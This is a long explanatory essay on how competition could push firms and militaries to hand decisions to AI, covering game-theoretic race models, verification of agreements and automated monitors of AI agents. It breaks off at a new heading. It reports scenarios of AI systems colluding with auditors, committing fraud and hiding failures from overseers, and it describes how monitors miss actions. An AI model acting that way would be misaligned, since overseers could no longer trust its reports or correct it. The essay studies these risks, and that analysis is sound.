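# How competition between AI-driven firms and militaries could cost humans control of their decisions

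## The argument that machine speed could take decisions out of human hands

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already make many decisions that people used to make, such as which emails reach an inbox and which card payments a bank blocks. Some researchers argue that competition could push this delegation much further than anyone intends. If AI systems act and improve faster than people can follow, an organisation that waits for human judgement may lose to a rival that does not. Each rival then has a reason to hand over more decisions, and this could continue until people no longer control the outcome, even if every AI system obeys its owner.

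The argument concerns three contests. An army whose officers must approve every strike may lose to one whose machines fire first. A company whose managers study every price and contract may lose its customers to one that leaves both to software. The third contest is between a company and its regulator, which have different goals. The company only has to stay ahead, because inspectors who need months to understand a practice can do little about a firm that changes it every week.

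Researchers often call this "passive" loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes people delegating important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in AI, after which the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Most research concerns "active" loss of control, in which AI systems themselves work against oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, noted that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study". Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies but left out passive loss of control, so their conclusion that loss of control is "weakly plausible" has no bearing on the argument about competition. That argument depends on its own reasoning and on what happens in real markets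 and wars.

### Three kinds of speed, two kinds of control

"Speed" can mean three advantages here. Reaction speed is how quickly an action follows a signal. For example, a car's automatic brake responds sooner than the driver can. Decision volume is the number of decisions an organisation makes in a given time. A spam filter that took as long over each message as a person does would still be useful, because it can judge millions of messages a day, more than any staff could read. Learning speed is how fast an organisation improves or replaces its systems and methods. If two bakeries serve their customers equally quickly, the one that adjusts its recipes every week will probably pull ahead of the one that adjusts them every year.

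A safeguard that works against one kind of speed may not work against another. A compulsory pause gives people time to react, and random sampling lets a few inspectors monitor a large number of decisions. Neither helps much when systems learn quickly, because the owner may have replaced a system by the time an inspector understands it.

Control needs a similar division. A person has nominal control if she has the formal authority to decide or to veto. Someone who taps "accept" under forty pages of terms and conditions has only nominal control, because she could refuse but has not understood the pages and needs the phone. To have effective control, a person must also be able to understand the decision well enough, and in time, to change it, and be able to make the change without unacceptable loss. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has effective control of the learner's car, at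 least at town speeds, because she sees the same road, has time to brake and loses nothing by stopping.

Requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect guarantees only nominal human control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, lists three conditions that make approval a formality: a pace too fast for scrutiny, no access to the underlying data, and institutions that reward speed over verification.

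In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the slowness of human action could nullify our "effective control" of machines. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can respond. Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output can switch it off at any time, but may still go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped.

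Wiener's factory owner could easily avoid this problem, though, by buying a slower machine or counting the bottles in the warehouse on Fridays. Later writers added rivals to the argument. If a rival doesn't stop to count, the owner may be unable to slow down or check without losing business.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it counts too little reaction time among the ways to lose control. But it also argues that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A ship's captain who lets a computer aim the guns at incoming missiles gives up control of the aiming, but she still decides whether to sail into a strait. If the guns save her ship, she has more control over what she cares about than before. The argument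 about machine speed therefore holds only if delegation spreads from low-level decisions, such as aiming the guns, to higher ones, such as where the ship goes and whether to fight at all.

### The five premises

Put as plainly as possible, the argument runs on five premises:

1. Machines act and learn faster than people at the decisions that settle the contest.
2. In some contests the faster side wins, even if its decisions are somewhat worse.
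3. Human sign-off costs speed.
4. Rivals cannot easily agree to stay slow.
5. Control is hard to recover after people give it up.

Where all five premises hold, any rival that stays slower loses profit, market share, security or influence. The pressure to avoid that loss pushes each rival to delegate more decisions to machines, until people have at most nominal control. The argument fails in any contest where even one premise is false, so its defenders have to make it separately for each contest. A version that covers "the economy" or "war" as a whole is too broad to assess.

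Even the claim that machines are faster is open to doubt, because a fast model does not make the organisation using it fast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, applications and adoption move on different timescales, and that transformative economic effects will take decades. If a hospital needs ten years to reorganise around a new tool, its staff also have ten years to learn how to oversee it. This is a good objection for hospitals, but a weaker one for trading desks or software companies, which can adopt a new system in an afternoon, so competition may take decisions out of human hands there first.

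Whether faster decisions win is a separate question, and the answer depends on the situation. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, worried about adversaries whose automated decisions are bad but faster, a concern raised in Luisa Rodriguez's interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre. If a missile is two minutes away, a mediocre decision now is better than an excellent one in three minutes, but a drug company gains nothing by rushing a useless compound into trials.

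Human sign-off can also come to take up a larger share of a project's time without anyone changing the rule. Suppose a board takes a week to approve a power station that takes five years to build. The week adds less than half a percent to the project. If robots could build the station in a month, the same week would add almost a quarter. As machines speed up the other steps, the remaining human step looks more wasteful. This is one way delegation might spread from routine tasks to the board's decisions.

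Opinions differ sharply on whether rivals could agree to keep decisions at human speed, sometimes within a single paper. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that AI systems should replace human operators. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because the same paper suggests that the best arms control might have each nation insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge, for fear of facing fully autonomous forces. If each side wants the other to hold back, they have something to bargain over, but each must be able to check that the other has kept its word.

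The fifth premise, that control is hard to recover, depends partly on the fourth. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that in both firms and militaries, dependence on AI builds up and becomes hard to undo. This is partly because people who stop making a decision forget how to make it, but much of the difficulty comes from competition. A firm that could rebuild its management in a year, but would be bankrupt in six months if it tried, has lost effective control even though no technical obstacle stands in its way. An agreement between rivals would make it easier to take decisions back, so the fourth and fifth premises are likely to be either both true or both false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and adds that expert opinion on the likelihood varies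 greatly.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that people would lose effective control, not that they would be poor, unhappy or dead. The stories that made the argument well known end in extinction or something close to it, but only with the further assumption that what the machines pursue differs from what people need.

### An economy without managers, and harm without a culprit

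One forerunner of those stories is *Ascended Economy?*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016). Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program, and each step increases profit. An algorithm-run fund comes to own the company, which eventually sells its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Algorithm-run banks lend to all these companies.

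Alexander himself objected that people found the first companies and later companies arise to supply those, so the whole chain should still end in something people want. A closed loop, such as a steel mine and a maker of mining robots that sell only to each other, would have to form by accident. He worried more that small deviations could add up over a hundred layers of suppliers, and that such companies would be nearly impossible to regulate. He also did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could grow.

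His objection addresses the fear that the economy would stop serving its customers, but it does less to show that people would keep control. An automated company could serve its customers very well even if no customer, shareholder or official could change how it does so.

The argument's other source is political science. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of sorting all AI risks into misuse, where someone uses the technology badly, and accidents, where it behaves in ways nobody intended. They added "structural risk", meaning harm that arises from the situation people are in, even if nobody misuses anything and every machine works as designed. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking timetables required quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which on one prominent reading helped turn a crisis into a world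 war, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Their more recent case is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that an over-sensitive system would make the vehicle look bad beside its competitors, while the chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A more careful engineer might have left the braking on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

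They did not think such situations were hopeless. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, show that states sometimes cooperate against a shared danger from technology, even in tense periods. Companies within a country also answer to its legislature and courts, but states have no such authority over them. This makes the premise about agreement harder to avoid in war than in commerce.

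### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch brought these two lines of thought together in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells the story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mainly with one another.

The scenario begins with software that reads a company's cash flows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions to managers, who soon find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and handle more of them at once, so they increasingly deal with each other. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. The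 courts are little help, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and the goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and production slowly uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch then tells the story twice more with changes. In one version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In the other, the banks adapt by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose significance. In all three versions, the pressure to produce more and faster persists, automation increases, and human control declines.

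Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even if different people lead at different moments and someone wanders off and has to catch up. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it. If competition works this way, correcting or closing a single company achieves little, because another takes its place. Critch therefore wants measures that ease competitive pressure, alongside efforts to give each AI system the right preferences, and he admits that nobody has worked out what a "tolerable level" of pressure would be. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) treats his idea as essentially the same as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

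A shorter story in the same post describes two countries that deter each other with automated attack detection. In one variant the system retaliates by itself, and in the other a team of people watches a screen under public orders to retaliate if it shows an attack. A false alarm destroys the world in both variants. The team has only nominal control because it cannot independently check the alarm and has orders not to hesitate.

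The three production webs show that the order of events could vary a good deal without changing the logic, but they cannot show that the outcome is robust in the real world. Critch wrote all three, and the regulators lose in each. It would be just as easy to write a version in which the large economies hold to a common reporting rule. The version with the adapting banks is the most useful because it gives a checkable reason for the regulators' defeat, which is that countries compete for the companies' business.

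### Judging by results

Critch's post prompted Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written some months earlier. In the story, AI systems run factories, choose investments and design drones. At first people understand everything the systems do, but later they no longer can. Engineers cannot say why one robot design is better than another, investors cannot assess a forecast about an economy that will look quite different in six months, and officers cannot picture a battle among billions of drones.

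So people judge by results, and they know that the products sell, their savings grow and their cities survive the war games. At first, they can catch the failures. One investment adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, the defending drones corrupt communications to hide that they let the enemy take a city. People respond sensibly by penalizing fraud that comes to light later, adding sensors and auditing the auditors. But machines build and run these checks too, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system.

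People lose effective control mainly because the system makes too many decisions to follow and learns too quickly. Reaction speed plays only a small part. Long after people have stopped understanding the system, they could still shut it down, and many are frightened enough to want to, but no country can do so alone without "resigning yourself to military irrelevance". This step of the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise. In the end, the systems for detecting trouble fail without any report showing it, and people are dead or powerless.

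Christiano described this as a world in which alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, is harder than he expects, society copes more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects, perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he gave such outcomes a "tens of percent" chance rather than calling them very likely. He added that a world nobody fully understands is not bad in itself. Most people could not explain how an Amazon warehouse works and rely on someone else to run it towards ends they like, but in his scenario there may be no such person.

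The most important caveat to the argument about speed is that the transition could be slow. Christiano guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years for the world to go from "kind of weird" to changing beyond recognition. He based his story on 3 years, which felt a bit fast to him, and he thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve problems as they arose.

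## When competition makes it costly to wait for a human

In Christiano's story, many people want to shut the machines down, but no country will do it alone. A simple game between two companies or two armies shows when it makes sense for each side to drop human sign-off, even though both would do better if both kept it.

### The delegation game

Two sides compete for a prize worth V. Each side either keeps human sign-off or automates, letting its AI systems act without it. If both are equally fast, each has an even chance of winning, so the contest is worth V/2 to each. A side that automates alone raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/2 + s, and its rival's chance falls to 1/2 − s. But each automated side also adds a probability p of an accident, such as a market crash or an unintended battle, that does damage D to each side.

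Suppose first that the rival keeps sign-off. By automating, a side gains sV in expected winnings and loses pD in expected damage. Now suppose the rival has automated. A side that still waits for its people gets (1/2 − s)V − pD, and if it automates too it gets V/2 − 2pD. The difference is again sV − pD. So automating is the better choice whatever the rival does, provided that

sV > pD.

If both sides follow this reasoning, their speed advantages cancel out and each again has an even chance of winning. But both now face the risk from two automated systems, so each is worse off by 2pD than if both had kept sign-off. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

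For example, let V = 100, s = 0.3 and p = 0.05. The table shows each side's expected payoff when an accident causes a loss of 200 and when it causes a loss of 700.

| | D = 200 | D = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep sign-off | 50 each | 50 each |
| One side automates | 70 for that side, 10 for its rival | 45 for that side, −15 for its rival |
| Both automate | 30 each | −20 each |

At D = 200, both automate and get 30 each instead of 50. At D = 700, neither does, because the expected damage of 35 is more than the 30 they could gain from speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments that must either pause work on superintelligent AI or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

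The switch comes at D = 600, and the worst results lie just below it. At D = 590, both sides automate and each expects to lose 9. Leaving the contest would be worse, because a side that leaves wins nothing and still expects to lose 29.5 to its rival's accidents. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found the same pattern in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

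Each side in the game counts only the damage to itself. If it also had to count the damage to its rival, it would automate only when sV > 2pD, which here means when D is below 300. That would save the two sides from harmful automation at D = 400 but not at D = 200. Neither calculation includes damage to anyone outside the contest.

The game also leaves out benefits that automation could bring to both sides. If automated companies make cheaper goods and sell more of them, the prize grows. At D = 200, it would have to grow by more than 40 for both companies to be better off than with sign-off. That is plausible in some industries, but wars rarely enlarge what the two sides are fighting over. Because the game treats accidents as the only harm, it can't show whether people would still lose control if delegation worked perfectly.

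### Getting the risk wrong

A small mistake about the risk can undo the restraint at D = 700. If one side believes that p is 0.04 rather than 0.05, it expects damage of 28 instead of 35 and automates. It ends up with 45 instead of 50, while its rival, which judged the risk correctly, drops to −15. If both make the mistake, each gets −20. Believing that an accident would do 550 in damage rather than 700 has the same effect. At D = 200, by contrast, a side would hold back only if it believed that p was above 0.15, three times its true value.

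Experience is a poor guide to how often rare accidents happen. If p is 0.05, an automated side has a 60% chance of getting through ten contests without causing an accident, and its managers may conclude that the system is safe. Nearly everyone interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated human approval as today's default, but many expected to loosen it. One interviewee from the energy industry wanted people to approve decisions at the start and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. This is reasonable if the trial period is long enough to reveal the accidents that matter, but a competitor's progress gives managers a reason to cut it short.

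The two sides can also misjudge s, the advantage of speed. At D = 700, a side that believes s is 0.4 rather than 0.3 will automate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it changes the balance of power.

People may not weigh the risk as the game assumes, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han studied 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers found no difference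 in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, though they had predicted more care at 90%.

In an exploratory analysis of the data, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included. In the delegation game, a side's best move doesn't depend on its rival's choice. If real managers copy their rivals anyway, one company's mistake about the risk could spread to others that had judged it correctly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models used more extreme strategies than people did in the same race, which matters if managers ask AI systems how fast to move.

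### When nobody has to choose

Automated firms could take over a market even if no manager ever changed their mind about sign-off. Suppose some firms have automated, the rest never will, and the automated firms' combined sales grow faster than the others' by g a year. The ratio of automated to other sales then grows by a factor of e^g each year, so the log odds of the automated firms' market share rise by g a year.

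A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 50% means even odds. To go from 1% to 50%, the logarithm of the odds has to rise by ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes 4.6/g years. At g = 0.05, that is about 92 years, which gives people ample time to pass laws or change their minds. At g = 0.5, it is about 9 years, and most of the change comes late. The automated firms would have 11% of the market after five years but 92% after fourteen.

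The cost of a shared accident, D, no longer affects this calculation, because an accident that shrinks all firms in the same proportion leaves their market shares unchanged, however bad it is. Selection could therefore favour automated firms even at D = 700, where two careful players would both have kept sign-off. Accidents would slow the spread of automated firms only if they hurt those firms more than their rivals.

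*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the idea that markets select firms in this way to the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that firms that fail to maximize profit risk elimination. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extended the idea to AI systems themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed.

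Hendrycks concludes that companies will remove human oversight "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without a serious error, and that companies that refuse will lose to their competitors. Hendrycks also concludes that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to make more money and more companies will copy it.

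The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the second conclusion. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI is similarly domesticated, because developers decide which systems to copy and customers decide which products survive. Selfish systems should therefore usually do badly. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger. They also warn that a domesticated system may still be dangerous, since an army might breed AI for lethality as some breeders bred dogs to fight.

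This is a strong reply to the claim about selfish AI, but a much weaker one to the claim about oversight. Customers who pick the cheapest reliable supplier help automated firms spread, without meaning to and probably without knowing who approved what. This could happen even if the AI systems involved were fully obedient. Customers could favour firms that keep human sign-off only if they could see which firms had it and were willing to pay for it.

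### More rivals and more knowledge

The best-known model of an AI race is about safety precautions in general, and human sign-off is one of them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

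The result depends on the number of teams (n), how much each team minds another's success (e, where 1 means as much as a disaster), and how widely capability varies between teams (μ). A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses precautions of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With e and μ both equal to 1, two teams each choose 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 1/5, which gives an 80% chance.

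More surprisingly, the danger rises when every team knows every team's capability. The same formulas then give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. A leader with a large advantage can be careful without losing its lead, but one who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions almost to nothing. Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

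Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the effect of companies knowing each other's progress. In their model, two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both risk a disaster that would end their profits whenever the leading company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, a race is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If it is high, a race is not stable, and the leader stops to let safety research or its rival catch up. In between, either can happen, depending on what the companies expect of each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

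The two results are compatible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close can only make them take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies keep choosing and can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Openness about progress therefore seems more useful in a long competition between companies than in a single decisive battle.

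*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the reasons for racing by modeling the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the laboratories still choose separately but arriving early no longer helps them win the commercial prize, they take 55 months and the chance is 12%. If the prize remains but each laboratory counts all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the chance is 33%.

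Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the importance of arriving early so that the laboratories would race at that pace. These numbers are therefore not forecasts, but the comparison is still informative because the delegation game has the same two parts, an advantage from speed and a harm that each side only partly takes into account. Reducing either part helps, but if speed brings no advantage, even a small risk of an accident makes waiting the better choice.

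### Where waiting costs little

In the example with D = 200, a side automates only if speed raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In some financial markets, where the first order to arrive takes the trade, the advantage can be far larger. In many other businesses, it is probably smaller than 10 points.

A company without close rivals has little to lose by waiting for a human. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how competition leads to a different shared harm. In its model, companies save on wages by replacing workers with AI, but the workers they lay off spend less. Each of N equal companies keeps all of its savings and bears only 1/N of the lost sales, so they all automate more than is good for their own profits. This excess grows with the number of rivals, and a monopolist has none because it bears the entire loss. A monopolist may still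 automate to cut costs, though, and customers who dislike the result can't switch to a rival.

Spare profit helps in another way, by letting a company survive while it waits for a human, even though waiting is still the worse choice. A family firm with loyal customers might accept slower growth for decades because its owners want to approve every large contract. In an industry where most firms barely break even, the same owners would soon have to sell the firm.

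Customers may also pay for human judgement, in which case automating lowers a firm's chance of winning. The evidence for this is thin, because the preference for human approval in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* came from people who build and run such systems, and many of them saw it as temporary. Law can restrict automation more firmly than preference does. In one interview, about defence surveillance, the paper found that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. But such a law doesn't bind the country's rivals.

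Speed also matters less when quality or supply decides who wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions once μ reaches 2, because skill then matters so much that cutting corners gains them too little. A chip factory that has already sold two years of output can't sell more by approving orders within a second. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments.

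### What an agreement to stay slow needs

Where the pressure is strong, both sides would gain from a deal to keep human sign-off. Suppose they play the game repeatedly with D = 200 and agree to wait. A side that secretly automates gets 70 per round instead of 50 until its rival notices. After that, both automate and each gets 30 per round. Compared with keeping the deal, the cheater gains 20 per round before discovery and loses 20 per round afterward, so a deal can hold if discovery is quick and the contest goes on long enough. If the first round settles everything, as a surprise attack might, the threat of later punishment can't deter cheating.

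One side could also try to lead by example, but this achieves nothing in the delegation game, because the rival's best choice doesn't depend on what the first side does. Published models give different results. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to caution can get its competitors to slow down. Gan finds that rivals might slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize, and that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

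AI companies have taken small steps towards a common rule. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of several rival companies soon supported the idea. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but it doesn't slow the race. When he made every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. It would have fallen further if the laboratories hadn't responded by racing faster.

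States have no court above them, so they usually rely on reciprocity, where each keeps its promise as long as the others do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists successes, including bans on blinding lasers and chemical weapons, and observes that arms control works better when it is clear what is allowed and what is forbidden. It works less well when many countries have access to the technology and one country's defection tempts the rest to defect too.

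Human sign-off is also unusually hard to verify. The same drone can wait for an officer's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that its owner can change in seconds, so an inspector can confirm the setting only at the time of the inspection. Even a permanent approval button would prove only nominal control, because an officer could press it without reviewing the attack.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because weapons need uranium that is much more highly enriched than the uranium used in power stations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted computations from prohibited ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that military software changes quickly and is hard to distinguish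 from civilian software.

Some researchers are more hopeful about agreements to limit the development of AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, the difficulties of verification could be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. Inspectors could count AI chips or re-run a sample of the work a country says it has done, as discussed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), although a determined state might spend billions of dollars to evade these checks. Engineers could also build chips that refuse forbidden tasks, but this may take several years. These methods work best for the training of large models, which needs thousands of specialized chips. Counting chips would not reveal whether a country had removed a person from a decision, because doing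 so needs no extra chips.

Rivals may find it easier to agree on a minimum delay before a system responds than on a requirement that a human decide, because they could check the delay by watching each other's forces, without seeing any software. If a system responds to an attack within a tenth of a second, its rivals can be sure that no human approved the response. A slower response doesn't prove that a human approved it, since the owner can program the system to wait, but waiting still gives up the system's advantage in reaction speed. A minimum delay would not limit how many decisions the system makes or how quickly it learns.

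## How people in charge lose the ability to check decisions

A minimum delay gives people time to check a decision, but only if there are enough people to do it. Suppose a bank has ten reviewers who check the loans its software proposes. Each works eight hours a day and spends twelve minutes on a loan, so the team can check 400 loans a day. If the software proposes 10,000 a day, the team can check only 4% of them.

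The bank could hire another 240 reviewers, but it would be paying 250 people for work a rival does with ten. If it keeps its ten reviewers, it can shorten the checks, check only a sample, or have another AI system do the checking.

To cover all 10,000 loans, the reviewers would have to spend less than 29 seconds on each. In that time they could notice a missing signature or an extra zero, but not work out whether the applicant can repay. The bank would keep full nominal control, because a person would still approve every loan, but it would lose most of its effective control.

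Checking a random sample lets the team keep spending twelve minutes on each loan it reviews, but leaves most loans unchecked. If 100 of the day's 10,000 loans are bad, a sample of 400 will contain about four of them and has a 98% chance of containing at least one. The bank will quickly learn that something is wrong, but about 96 bad loans will go through that day. Rare disasters are harder to find. If the software proposes one ruinous loan a day, the team has a 4% chance of catching each one and a 29% chance of catching none in 30 days.

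Having another AI system check the decisions looks much better on paper. Anthropic built such a check for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software by running commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. If the bank's check did equally well, it would miss 17 of the 100 bad loans and flag the other 83, along with about 40 good ones. Reviewing those 123 loans would take the team about 25 of its 80 hours. The team would run out of time again at about 33,000 loans a day.

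A second AI system that checks an agent's actions can be good at spotting danger and still misjudge what people want. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the checking system recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to clean up some changes has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Someone also has to measure how often the check fails. Anthropic did this partly with cases in which its employees had refused an action. If people stop reviewing actions, they will produce fewer such cases.

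### Accepting the machine's answer

A reviewer who spends twelve minutes on a loan may lean on the software's recommendation, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. The arithmetic assumes that she forms her own opinion of the loan. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias, following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the software has not flagged.

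In medical experiments, clinicians have followed wrong suggestions attributed to AI and overlooked cancers that an AI missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

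Both experiments included far more AI errors than real systems make, so we can't use them to estimate how many cancers reviewers miss in practice because of automation bias. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions has good reason to stop checking.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports what looks like a much smaller effect. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. The advice also corrected 29 wrong judgements, so it did slightly more harm than good on this question. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but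 it made their errors larger.

These experts had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. *Trusting the Tool* lists committing first among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Explanations of the machine's answer are less dependable. They help when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem, but otherwise they can make people trust wrong answers more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors if each correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

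Knowing about AI doesn't reliably stop people from trusting its advice too much. A survey experiment gave national security scenarios to 9,000 people in nine countries and found automation bias among those who knew a little about AI. The effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The course therefore didn't fully protect them from bad advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

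### How approval habits change

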